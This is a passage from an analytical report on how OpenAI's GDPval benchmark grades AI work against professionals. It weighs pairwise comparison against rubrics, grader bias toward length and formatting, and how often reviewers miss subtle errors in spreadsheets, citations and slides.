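- whether graders ranked several AI deliverables at once, and whether they judged the models in batches
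- the number of graders, and the share of verdicts that came from the busiest ones
- whether the confidence intervals allow for repeated tasks and repeated graders
- how many different professionals produced the human deliverables, and how a second professional's work scored against them

The last item is the most expensive. At GDPval's median wages, a second deliverable for each of the 220 public tasks would cost about $79,000, not including grading. OpenAI could start with a few occupations, preferably ones where it wants to claim that a model has reached parity.

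## Comparing two works or scoring each against a checklist

GDPval's graders choose between two deliverables. They could instead score each one against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that usually carry points. OpenAI has released rubrics for its public tasks, including the auditing checklist with its 5 points for formatting.

### The case for comparing

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring either one. Two graders can agree that one workbook is better without agreeing on what deserves a 4 out of 5.

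Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested comparison and scoring with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared pairs of them. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores, where 1 means that all experts ranked the paintings identically. Agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers used the same number of judgments from each method, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. But the experts scored their general impressions rather than working through a checklist, so the study is better evidence about rating scales than about checklists.

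Supporters of comparison also argue that experts recognize qualities they would struggle to list beforehand. A lawyer can tell that one brief is more persuasive without having a criterion for persuasiveness. A senior auditor may see that a sample would be a waste of time to test even though it meets every stated condition.

### The case for checklists

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and AI systems grade legal writing, argues for rubrics mainly because they make grades open to checking. Anyone can read the standard, see how the grader applied it and dispute a particular point. A bare preference gives a student no reasons or feedback. It only ranks the work against whatever it was compared with, so it can't show that both works are unusable. Nagl builds rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may affect the review's conclusions.

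GDPval's graders write down their reasons, which partly answers this objection. But they choose what to mention, so if a grader's comments leave out a column, readers can't tell whether the grader checked it. A rubric can require graders to check specific details. Graders B and C, who overlooked the reversed quarters in the audit workbook, would probably have caught the mistake if one criterion had read "the entity that went from 23 clients to 22 shows a change of −4.3%".

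Rubrics can also make graders more consistent. In a German mock law exam that Nagl cites, grades for the same work were spread over 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one.

The points can still add up to the wrong verdict. Suppose the auditing rubric gave 3 points for the calculated changes. A workbook with every change backwards would lose 3 points, while an accurate but messy one could lose all 5 formatting points. Nagl describes a similar problem in a Polish study of a legal qualifying exam. An AI grader that had the examiners' criteria gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

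A rubric also covers only what its author thought of. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of AI on legal and financial questions, experts had to write criteria that each covered one thing, didn't overlap and together described a perfect answer. Other experts then reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. This agreement supports the listed criteria, but reviewing them one at a time is a poor way to notice missing ones.

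### What happened when lawyers used both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the two methods on professional work. It uses 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor or drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task that awarded points for substance, structure and style and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

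To judge the methods, the researchers needed work whose quality they knew in advance. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. It wrote 50 versions for each task at each level. The researchers kept the differences between levels modest on purpose. As a check, they had GPT-5.4 compare the outputs, and it preferred excellent ones to good ones 69% of the time and good ones to intermediate ones 67% of the time.

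The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no option to call a tie. The lawyer then used the other method on the next task. Together, the lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
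| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubrics, the middle row shows how often a lawyer gave the higher-level output the higher score, counting ties as half. The 12.7-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points.

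Comparing two works takes less time than scoring each against a rubric, but the difference depends on the design. In JudgmentBench, each output appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so the lawyer had often already read at least one of the pair. Rubric scores can also be reused across comparisons. To compare seven AI models with one professional, a grader would make seven comparisons or score eight deliverables. At JudgmentBench's median times, the comparisons would take about 13 minutes and the scoring about 38.

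### Why the pooled rankings look so much better

A third of the lawyers' individual comparisons went against the intended order, but the same verdicts produced a correlation of 0.908. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation after combining the judgments of about 17 lawyers on each pair of levels in each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. The combined comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the intended order.

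The correlation scale also makes the gap look larger. With only three levels, a correct order scores 1, an order with two neighboring levels swapped scores 0.5, and random orders average 0. Lawyers would reach about 0.908 by getting the order right in 24 or 25 tasks and swapping one neighboring pair in each of the rest.

The combined rubric scores were correct for only 51 of the 90 pairs. Adding more lawyers might not have helped because, as Yang and colleagues point out, average rubric scores converge on whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be what the researchers varied.

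GDPval's win rates are averages of single verdicts, so the relevant figures are 66.9% for comparing two works and 54.2% for scoring each against a checklist. Comparison still did better, but an individual lawyer's choice was a weak guide to the intended level.

The lawyers didn't agree with each other much either. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Any two lawyers made the same choice 55.3% of the time, while chance would produce 55.7% given how often they favored the higher level overall. There is no sign that they agreed beyond this shared tendency to favor the higher levels.

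These figures can't be compared with GDPval's 70.8%, because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs. More than one lawyer compared the same pair only three times. With rubric scoring, more than one lawyer graded the same output 206 times, with a moderate reliability of 0.442. JudgmentBench therefore can't show which method makes graders agree more about the same work.

### Is comparison more valid?

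The conclusion that comparison is the more valid method follows only if the intended order was right and the rubrics had a fair chance of detecting it.

All six qualities rose and fell together in the outputs, whereas one real memo may have deeper analysis and another more precise wording. Nagl objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics record well. Yang and colleagues later tested outputs with mixed strengths and found a similar advantage for comparison, but GPT-5.4 did the grading instead of a lawyer.

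The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a lawyer could have done well by choosing the document that looked more thorough. Lawyers stopped preferring the excellent outputs once the researchers replaced the weaker ones with longer versions.

The rubrics could do little to separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues looked at individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between levels were ties. Excellent outputs beat intermediate ones on 14.1% of criterion-level comparisons and lost on 10.5%. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. If two memos on a company's defective incorporation papers both explain how to ratify them, both get the points, even if one explanation is more nuanced. Similar scores may mean only that both memos met the stated requirements.

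When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the "excellent" outputs earned more points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but lost more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), so they finished slightly behind. If those deductions were deserved, some "excellent" outputs contained more mistakes, which a lawyer choosing between two documents in a couple of minutes could easily have missed. However, removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric results, so the problem may have been specific to the AI grader.

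JudgmentBench differs most from GDPval in how long graders spent. Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on a judgment and allowed them to skim source documents that could run past 100 pages. Half the comparisons took less than two minutes. The rubrics averaged 13 criteria, and lawyers typically spent about 20 seconds on each, including the time to read the output. GDPval's graders spent 109 minutes on a task they hadn't seen before. JudgmentBench's comparisons matched the intended order 70.8% of the time in the slower half of evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half, while rubric scoring was barely better in the slower half. More time may therefore help comparison, but hardly any of these lawyers took long enough to recheck a document's substance.

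The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, chose the higher-level output only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this difference could be chance. They may also have cared less about the qualities that the researchers had increased in the higher-level output.

JudgmentBench is good evidence that lawyers notice a general difference in thoroughness more readily when they see two documents together, but much weaker evidence that comparison would help them identify which report contains a wrong figure.

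### How narrow questions produce near-perfect agreement

Results from Google DeepMind's MKA benchmark suggest the opposite, at least on agreement. The benchmark consists of 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, scans and other visual material. Experts wrote an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. To test the grading, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (*MKA*, 2026) took one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks and had three experts grade it independently, without knowing which model had made it.

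Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. About 70% of the verdicts were passes, counting criteria by weight, so the experts would have agreed roughly 58% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was still 0.996, so it was not high merely because nearly everything passed or nearly everything failed.

Singh and colleagues expected this, because each criterion is a factual check that states the value, tolerance or feature the grader should find. The expert who wrote it has already done the difficult part. The study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, and the researchers removed some redundant ones that strong deliverables passed.

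Lawyers grading AI legal research in *Legal Research Bench*, which Nagl describes, gave yes-or-no answers. Other rubrics leave more to the grader's judgment. In *Exposía* (2026), graders scored students' research proposals on matters such as motivation and methodology.

| What graders scored | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|
| Stated values and features (MKA) | 0.996 |
| Yes-or-no criteria for legal research (*Legal Research Bench*) | 0.64 |
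| Research proposals (*Exposía*) | 0.20 |

The statistics differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the spread. A rubric's format matters less than how much judgment it leaves to the grader.

Graders can agree almost perfectly on whether a work meets a criterion even when the criterion is a bad one. If the auditing rubric requires a sample of 22 rows, every grader will fail a workbook with an equally defensible sample of 68, and the agreement rate will be 100%. Auditors still disagree about the sample size, but whoever wrote the criterion chose a side before grading began. A criterion that requires only "a percentage change for each row" would also get full agreement, and every grader would pass a workbook with the changes backwards.

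Researchers can measure how much scores depend on who wrote the rubric by having several people write rubrics for the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) ran a similar test with AI-written rubrics and an AI grader. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. Experts may write more consistent rubrics than a model does, but MKA's 99.8% doesn't reflect this source of variation because its graders shared one rubric per task.

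Clearer wording can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria that a panel of five AI graders disagreed about most. On news summaries, agreement within the panel rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the panel's scores came no closer to those of human experts. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The same could happen with human graders if they all follow a misleading clarification.

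A rubric score also measures something different from a win rate. The best model in MKA satisfied 73.3% of the weighted criteria, but without a professional's score on the same rubrics, that figure does not show whether the model performs as well as a professional.

### Working through a checklist before comparing

The two methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A grader could check both deliverables against a rubric and then choose the better one overall, regardless of the point totals. The rubric would make the grader look at the reversed column, and in the final choice the grader could still account for a flaw the rubric doesn't list or a mistake serious enough to outweigh good formatting. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics in this supporting role but didn't test it, and Nagl lists such hybrids as an open problem.

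The nearest evidence comes from AI graders. *CriterAlign* (2026) reports how well they predicted which of two pieces of code people would prefer. When a grader scored each piece separately on every criterion and then compared the results, it was right about 50% of the time. When it compared the two pieces directly on each criterion, it was right 61.8% of the time. With a single overall comparison and no criteria, it was right 60.4% of the time, so most of the gain came from comparing the pieces directly and little from the checklist. But the test measured only how well graders predicted human preference, so it might understate the usefulness of a checklist that exposes hidden mistakes.

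The order of the steps probably matters. Graders who pick a winner first may let that impression influence their answers on each criterion (the halo effect). Starting with the rubric reduces this risk but may narrow their attention to what it lists. It would help to ask at the end whether the rubric left out anything important. Nagl proposes something similar for exams, with a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, set aside for sound work that the rubric's author didn't foresee. The grader may award these points only with a written reason.

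Graders could also record whether each deliverable is good enough to send to a client. Zhao and colleagues did the equivalent for paintings. They ranked the paintings using comparisons, then set the scale using the scores on which experts agreed most. A benchmark that collected both kinds of judgment could report how often the AI won and how often its work was usable.

OpenAI already has the tasks, deliverables and rubrics to try this. Half its graders could work through the rubric before comparing, while the other half compare straight away, using pairs in which one deliverable contains a mistake known to the researchers. Some of those mistakes should be ones the rubric doesn't mention. Otherwise the test would favor the rubric group and wouldn't show whether the checklist had made them less likely to notice other mistakes.

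## Preference for polish, length and formatting

Graders can see a workbook's layout or a memo's length as soon as they open the file, but finding a wrong total or a missing clause takes work. They may therefore give appearance too much weight. Appearance is part of most professional work, though, so preferring the better-looking deliverable is a bias only when appearance affects the verdict more than the work's purpose justifies.

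Suppose someone improves a deliverable's appearance without touching its content, and its chance of winning rises by $m$ percentage points. If the change makes the work more useful to the client, it deserves some rise, $d$. The bias is the difference:

$$b = m - d$$

An experiment can measure $m$, but someone who knows what the client needs has to judge $d$. The bias can also be negative, for example if auditors who care only about the numbers ignore a layout that would have saved the client an hour.

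One of JudgmentBench's legal tasks is to make a chart comparing three financing options for a company's board. If one lawyer gives each option a row in a table and another presents the same facts in four pages of prose, the board can decide faster from the table and is less likely to mix up two of the options. A grader who prefers the table is therefore judging the work correctly.

Length is harder to judge. Suppose two lawyers advise a client who wants to end a lease early. One writes a two-page memo concluding that the client can. The other writes three pages, because she also explains that the client lost this right by subletting part of the building. The longer memo should win easily because of that explanation, not because of its length. If its third page only repeated the first two, that page should count slightly against it.

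A polished slide deck might add budgets of $1.2 million, $1.9 million and $2.5 million and show a total of $4.6 million instead of $5.6 million, while a plainer deck gets the total right. If the client is going to approve spending based on that slide, good design can't make up for the error. A grader who prefers the polished deck either noticed the error and forgave it, which is a clear preference for polish, or never added up the numbers. Polish could also contribute to that oversight if a professional look makes graders less inclined to check.

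### Padding and reformatting the same content

Padding is the cleanest way to test for this bias because it deserves no reward, so $d$ is zero or below and any gain it produces is due to bias.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran such a test with experts at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They took ten reviews of submitted papers and wrote a longer version of each, taking care to add nothing useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and restated the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

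Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or supervised their reviewing, each rated one version chosen at random. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version got the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. A 64% win rate would be well above parity, although the padding had only made the reviews slower to read.

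This is strong evidence that experts can mistake length for quality, but the effect may differ in size in a pairwise comparison, because nobody in the experiment saw both versions. A grader who saw them side by side might notice the repetition in the longer one, or might find it even more impressive by contrast.

Experts don't always reward length. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, one from a small AI model and one from a version of it with extra training. The version with extra training won 70.5% of the comparisons, and its longer stories did not win significantly more or less often than its shorter ones. Fiction readers have less reason to take length as a sign of thoroughness than readers of legal memos or reviews.

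There is less evidence from experts on formatting alone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had an AI model rewrite short answers to change mainly one feature, such as turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. Rewriting can accidentally change other things, so they had the model rewrite the list back into plain text and compared those two versions, since both had been rewritten.

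Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They preferred the structured version about as often as reward models (AI models trained to predict human preferences), which chose it roughly nine times out of ten. In a set of ordinary answer pairs, where the content differed too, people chose the structured answer only 65.5% of the time. Formatting probably matters most when the grader sees little else to choose between. But some of this preference was deserved, because a numbered list of health benefits is easier to scan than a sentence.

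### The lawyers' length reversal

In JudgmentBench, the higher-level output was almost always longer, and the "excellent" outputs were typically twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Yang and colleagues tested how much length mattered by reversing the lengths.

They kept each excellent output and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

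where $w_E$ is the length of the excellent output and $w_B$ that of the original weaker one. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the new intermediate memo would have about 2,250. The gap is still 750 words, but now the weaker memo is longer. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons, each matched to a pair they had judged before.

| Excellent output compared with | Judgments | Excellent wins when longer | Excellent wins when shorter |
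|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues split it into a part associated with length, $L$, and a part due to everything else, $Q$. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that $Q$ stays the same when the lengths are reversed:

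$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or about 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. The excellent outputs' original win rate was 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. With lengths balanced, the model predicts a 57.0% win rate for them.

With only 12 lawyers, the 66% has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%, and that interval doesn't account for verdicts on the same task being related.

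Yang and colleagues rightly don't call all of this bias. They asked a capable model for a much longer document rather than padding the weaker outputs, and the model may have used the space for useful analysis, such as the sublease exception in the lease memo. In that case, the longer document was better and the lawyers were right to prefer it. If the extra analysis made the weaker outputs as good as the excellent ones, so that $Q$ was zero in the second round, $L$ would be only 6.3 points, or 31% of the original advantage. If the model instead filled the space with repetition and made the weaker outputs worse, 66% would be too low.

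In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level output 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest (under about 340 words) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (over 960 words). Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is. A lawyer in a hurry might well use that shortcut. GDPval's graders had much more time, so length may have affected them less.

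A follow-up could separate the two explanations with a design that *Judging the Judges* (2026) used on AI graders, which tests each grader with both padded and shortened answers. Lawyers who like length for its own sake and lawyers who value completeness would both prefer the original memo to a shortened one, but only the first group would prefer a padded memo to the original.

### What GDPval shows about formatting

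Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models in GDPval's original results and was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. It had the highest win rate for every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues interpret this as better visual and aesthetic ability, but caution that jobs requiring plain text differ from those requiring slides or spreadsheets. OpenAI also ran Claude through Claude's consumer app to include a new file-creation feature, so Claude and GPT-5 worked with different tools.

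Graders' written reasons are consistent with a preference for polish but don't prove one. Graders cited broken formatting about half as often for Claude as for GPT-5 (2.58% of samples) and factual errors slightly more often (2.68%). But they also cited missing content less often for Claude (3.79%), so its advantage wasn't only cosmetic.

GPT-5's 5-point gain followed a long prompt, much of it about appearance. The instructions were to convert every page or slide to an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and use fonts that work on any computer. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its work visually rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

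The 5-point gain may reflect more than better formatting, because the prompt also asked for substance. It told GPT-5 to match each instruction in the request to the part of the deliverable that fulfilled it, to submit complete work, and to open every file before submitting. Following those steps may reveal a missing section as well as a crooked chart. In the same round of work, OpenAI also let the model fetch material from the web and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The paper attributes the gain to prompting in one place and to prompting combined with these changes in another. For comparison, giving GPT-5 more time to reason raised its win rate by up to 6.1 points without special instructions about layout.

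Even if formatting had produced the whole gain, the experts might not have been biased, since a client would probably send back a PDF full of black squares.

OpenAI could isolate the effect of formatting by making controlled changes to finished deliverables. The budget deck, for example, could have four versions, with a plain or polished design and the right or wrong total. Graders would compare each version with the same human deck. If better design raised the win rate by 15 percentage points and correcting the total raised it by 5, graders would be giving design far too much weight for a client who relies on the total. Asking graders afterwards whether they had noticed the wrong total would separate those who forgave it from those who missed it. At GDPval's average grading cost of $86 per comparison, 400 comparisons would cost about $34,000.

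### Correcting for style with statistics

Researchers who can't change the work sometimes try to correct for its appearance afterwards. A 2023 study by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, shows why. Health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers with those that physicians had posted on an online forum, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so the result doesn't separate the quality of the advice from its length.

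AlpacaEval, an automated test in which an AI model compares chatbots' answers, had a similar problem with length. In 2024 its developers introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates and removes the effect of length on winning. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this brought AlpacaEval's results closer to Chatbot Arena's rankings, which come from human votes. That suggests the AI grader had favored length more than people did, but it doesn't show that people were indifferent to length.

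Chatbot Arena then applied the same idea to its own votes and added formatting. For two competitors A and B, the calculation is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. $\Delta$ is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that difference correlates with winning. The $\beta$ values are the competitors' strengths after adjusting for that difference. Ranking competitors by $\beta$ amounts to predicting who would win if all the answers had the same length and formatting.

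Adjusting for length can remove a real difference in quality, as the lease memos show. Suppose lawyers A and B each write 100 memos. In 60 cases a real exception applies, which A covers in an extra page and B misses. A wins 54 of those 60. In the other 40 cases the memos are equally long and each lawyer wins 20, so A wins 74% overall. Because A wins 90% of the time with an extra page and 50% without one, the regression attributes A's whole advantage to length and gives A an adjusted win rate of 50%.

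If A's extra page had been padding, the data would look the same and 50% would be the right answer. Someone has to read the memos to tell whether the page is padding or useful content. One analysis summarized in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, though it studied AI graders. If the same is true of experts, adjusting for length would mostly remove real differences in quality.

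Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjusting for style improves a ranking, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. After they accounted for which models wrote the answers, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% chance. When they also adjusted for length and language, the figure fell to 11%. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effects of the three.

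Each feature has a modest effect, but the effects add up for a model that uses all of the features. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting for formatting makes the ranking more accurate, though the new order may look more plausible. They compared both rankings with seven tests of ability that don't rely on people's preferences, including tests of science, mathematics and coding. The raw ranking matched all seven slightly better than the adjusted one, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Stronger models may also organize their answers better. They recommend publishing the two rankings side by side, which lets readers see how much depends on style without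 claiming that either ranking is right.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,571 preferences from 357 users of a website where clinicians enter their own medical questions and compare two AI answers. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for rejected ones. After adjustment, bold text and lists still predicted preference, but length did not. Model ratings before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, though the top model fell to third place.

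Wu and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that length contributes little to clinicians' perception of quality once other factors are taken into account. The estimate for length was close to zero but had a wide margin of error, and if the longer answers also had more lists, the calculation may have attributed the effect of length to the lists. When clinicians explained their choices, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. A more detailed answer is usually longer, so controlling for length may have hidden part of what they valued.

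A single adjustment for length also assumes that everyone has the same taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that length influenced people's ratings of AI responses more than any quality they had been asked about in a survey. But people who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations rewarded length less. Professionals probably differ in the same way. Subtracting the average preference for length would be wrong for both a litigator who wants every argument in a memo and a chief executive who wants one page.

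### Asking about analysis and presentation separately

A benchmark can measure presentation directly instead of estimating its effect afterwards. AA-Briefcase, a test of AI on long business projects by the company Artificial Analysis, does this. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes three kinds of grading. Pass-or-fail checks establish whether a deliverable follows the instructions and reaches the right conclusions. Two separate pairwise comparisons of AI deliverables then determine which has the better analysis and which is more professionally presented. Artificial Analysis wanted to expose work that looks polished but is wrong.

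The scores separate models to some extent. At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on the checks and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation. Despite leading on analysis, Fable 5 passed every check on only 3% of tasks.

Asking graders separate questions about presentation and analysis would be useful in GDPval too. An AI that won 65% of comparisons on presentation and 35% on analysis could win 50% overall, and so could an AI with the reverse scores. A client might have to redo the first AI's work but could fix the second AI's slides in an hour.

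But asking about qualities separately doesn't guarantee independent answers. In Goldberg's experiment, the experts also rated each review on four specific criteria, and padding raised all four ratings. The rating for whether the review covered everything it should rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. Length can therefore have an especially strong effect on judgments of thoroughness, and AA-Briefcase's analysis question asks which deliverable is "more thorough, analytically rigorous, and well-supported". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also describes the better analysis as the "better-structured" one, so the analysis question still partly covers presentation.

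A benchmark could reduce the overlap by assigning the two questions to different graders and giving those who judge the analysis a plain version of each file. It could also replace "more thorough" with a question about what the client could do with the work, such as whether the memo covers every circumstance that would change the advice.

According to the same methodology page, AI models make all of AA-Briefcase's judgments, so its results don't show whether human experts can judge analysis separately from presentation. The benchmark also combines its three scores into one headline rating. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 1,811 to 1,796, and a lead that small could come entirely from better-looking slides. A company that puts everything into its own template would do better to use the checks and the analysis score instead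 of the headline rating.

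## Missing subtle errors in long reports, spreadsheets and slides

A grader who doesn't notice a wrong total on an AI's slide will judge the deck as if the total were right, and may prefer it to the human's deck for its layout or analysis. A win rate therefore reflects serious errors only to the extent that graders catch them, and some kinds are very hard to catch.

### What a grader has to do to find an error

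Suppose a cell in a budget workbook adds up rows 4 to 18, but the costs run to row 19. The total looks plausible, so to find the mistake the grader has to click on the cell, read the formula and compare its range with the column. Nothing sets the bad formula apart, so the grader has to check every other formula the same way. Many people instead look over the spreadsheet to see whether it seems reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this "eyeballing" and knows of no evidence that it catches even the most serious errors.

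Panko also points out that there is rarely an independent answer to check a spreadsheet against, but GDPval's graders have a second workbook for the same task. If two totals should match and don't, the grader knows that at least one is wrong and where to look. This helps less when the AI and the professional have built their budgets differently.

To check a citation, a grader has to look up the source and, if it exists, read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim, and a report may have dozens of citations. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on surface cues, including the number of citations, so invented citations could even raise a report's rating.

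Professionals sometimes miss invented citations. Fortune (2026) reported that the startup GPTZero had found hundreds of them in at least 53 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, although at least three reviewers had read each paper. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior barrister in Australia who apologized to a court for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case. Neither case shows how often professionals miss invented citations, because nobody counted the ones that reviewers and lawyers caught.

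An omitted exception is even harder to catch. In the earlier lease example, the shorter memo didn't mention that the client had lost the right to leave because it had sublet. Every sentence in that memo could be accurate, so rereading it wouldn't help. The grader has to think of the exception, find it in the client's files or see it in the other memo. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), a review of the research, says people rarely detect omissions, especially those that come from misunderstanding the situation.

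A grader can spot a chart that contradicts its table using only the deliverable, but this requires checking each bar against its row, and the chart and table may be several slides apart. Even the AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found only 61.9% of the mistakes that researchers had planted in tables and figures, and 53.8% of the faulty cross-references.

A public GDPval task can have up to 17 reference files, so graders on a large task have to choose which checks to do.

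### How missed errors change the win rate

Suppose the AI's work has a serious error in 30% of cases and the human's never does. When the grader notices no error, the AI wins 60% of the time, perhaps because its work is better presented. When the grader notices a serious error, the AI loses. If graders notice a share $d$ of the errors, the AI's win rate is

$$w = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.3d)$$

If graders notice every error, the AI wins 42% of comparisons. If they notice half the errors it wins 51%, and if they notice none it wins 60%. Its win rate passes 50% once graders notice fewer than about 56% of the errors. Random grading errors would have pulled the 42% towards 50% but not beyond it.

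Human work has errors too, and graders also miss some of those. Let $a$ be the share of AI deliverables in which the grader notices a serious error, and $b$ the same share for human deliverables. Assume that the errors occur independently, that a noticed error on only one side decides the comparison, and that the AI otherwise wins 60% of the time. Then

$$w = b(1-a) + 0.6\,[(1-a)(1-b) + ab]$$

The AI's error rate is 30% in every row of this table.

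| Human work with a serious error | AI errors noticed | Human errors noticed | Win rate with full detection | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | n/a | 42% | 51% |
| 15% | 50% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| 37% | 50% | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 56% | 51% |

If graders are equally likely to notice AI and human errors, the bias disappears when about 37% of human deliverables have a serious error, not 30%. Human errors have to be more common than AI errors because missing one changes the AI's chance of winning by less. A missed AI error raises that chance from 0 to 60%, while a missed human error lowers it from 100% to 60%. Above 37%, missed errors hurt the AI. They also hurt it in the last row, where graders notice AI errors more easily, as they might if they recognize the AI's work and check it more carefully.

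Professionals make mistakes too. Panko lists inspections, most by commercial auditing firms, that found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use. *To Err Is Human* reports 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 published AI papers, 86 of them judged substantive. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, physicians writing by hand also omitted the items missing from the AI's drafts 58% of the time, which may mean that those items weren't important.

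In GDPval, though, the professionals' deliverables probably had fewer serious errors left than the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues define a task as including the professional's deliverable, and reviewers had already checked the tasks, while the AI's work went straight to the graders. Errors that graders missed therefore probably raised the AI win rates.

### Detection rates in seeded-error studies

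A seeded-error study plants known mistakes in a document and counts how many the reviewers find. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. The medical journal *BMJ* tested its reviewers twice. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee and colleagues, 1998), it sent 420 reviewers an accepted paper with eight added weaknesses, and 221 returned reports. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), it asked 607 reviewers to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in method.

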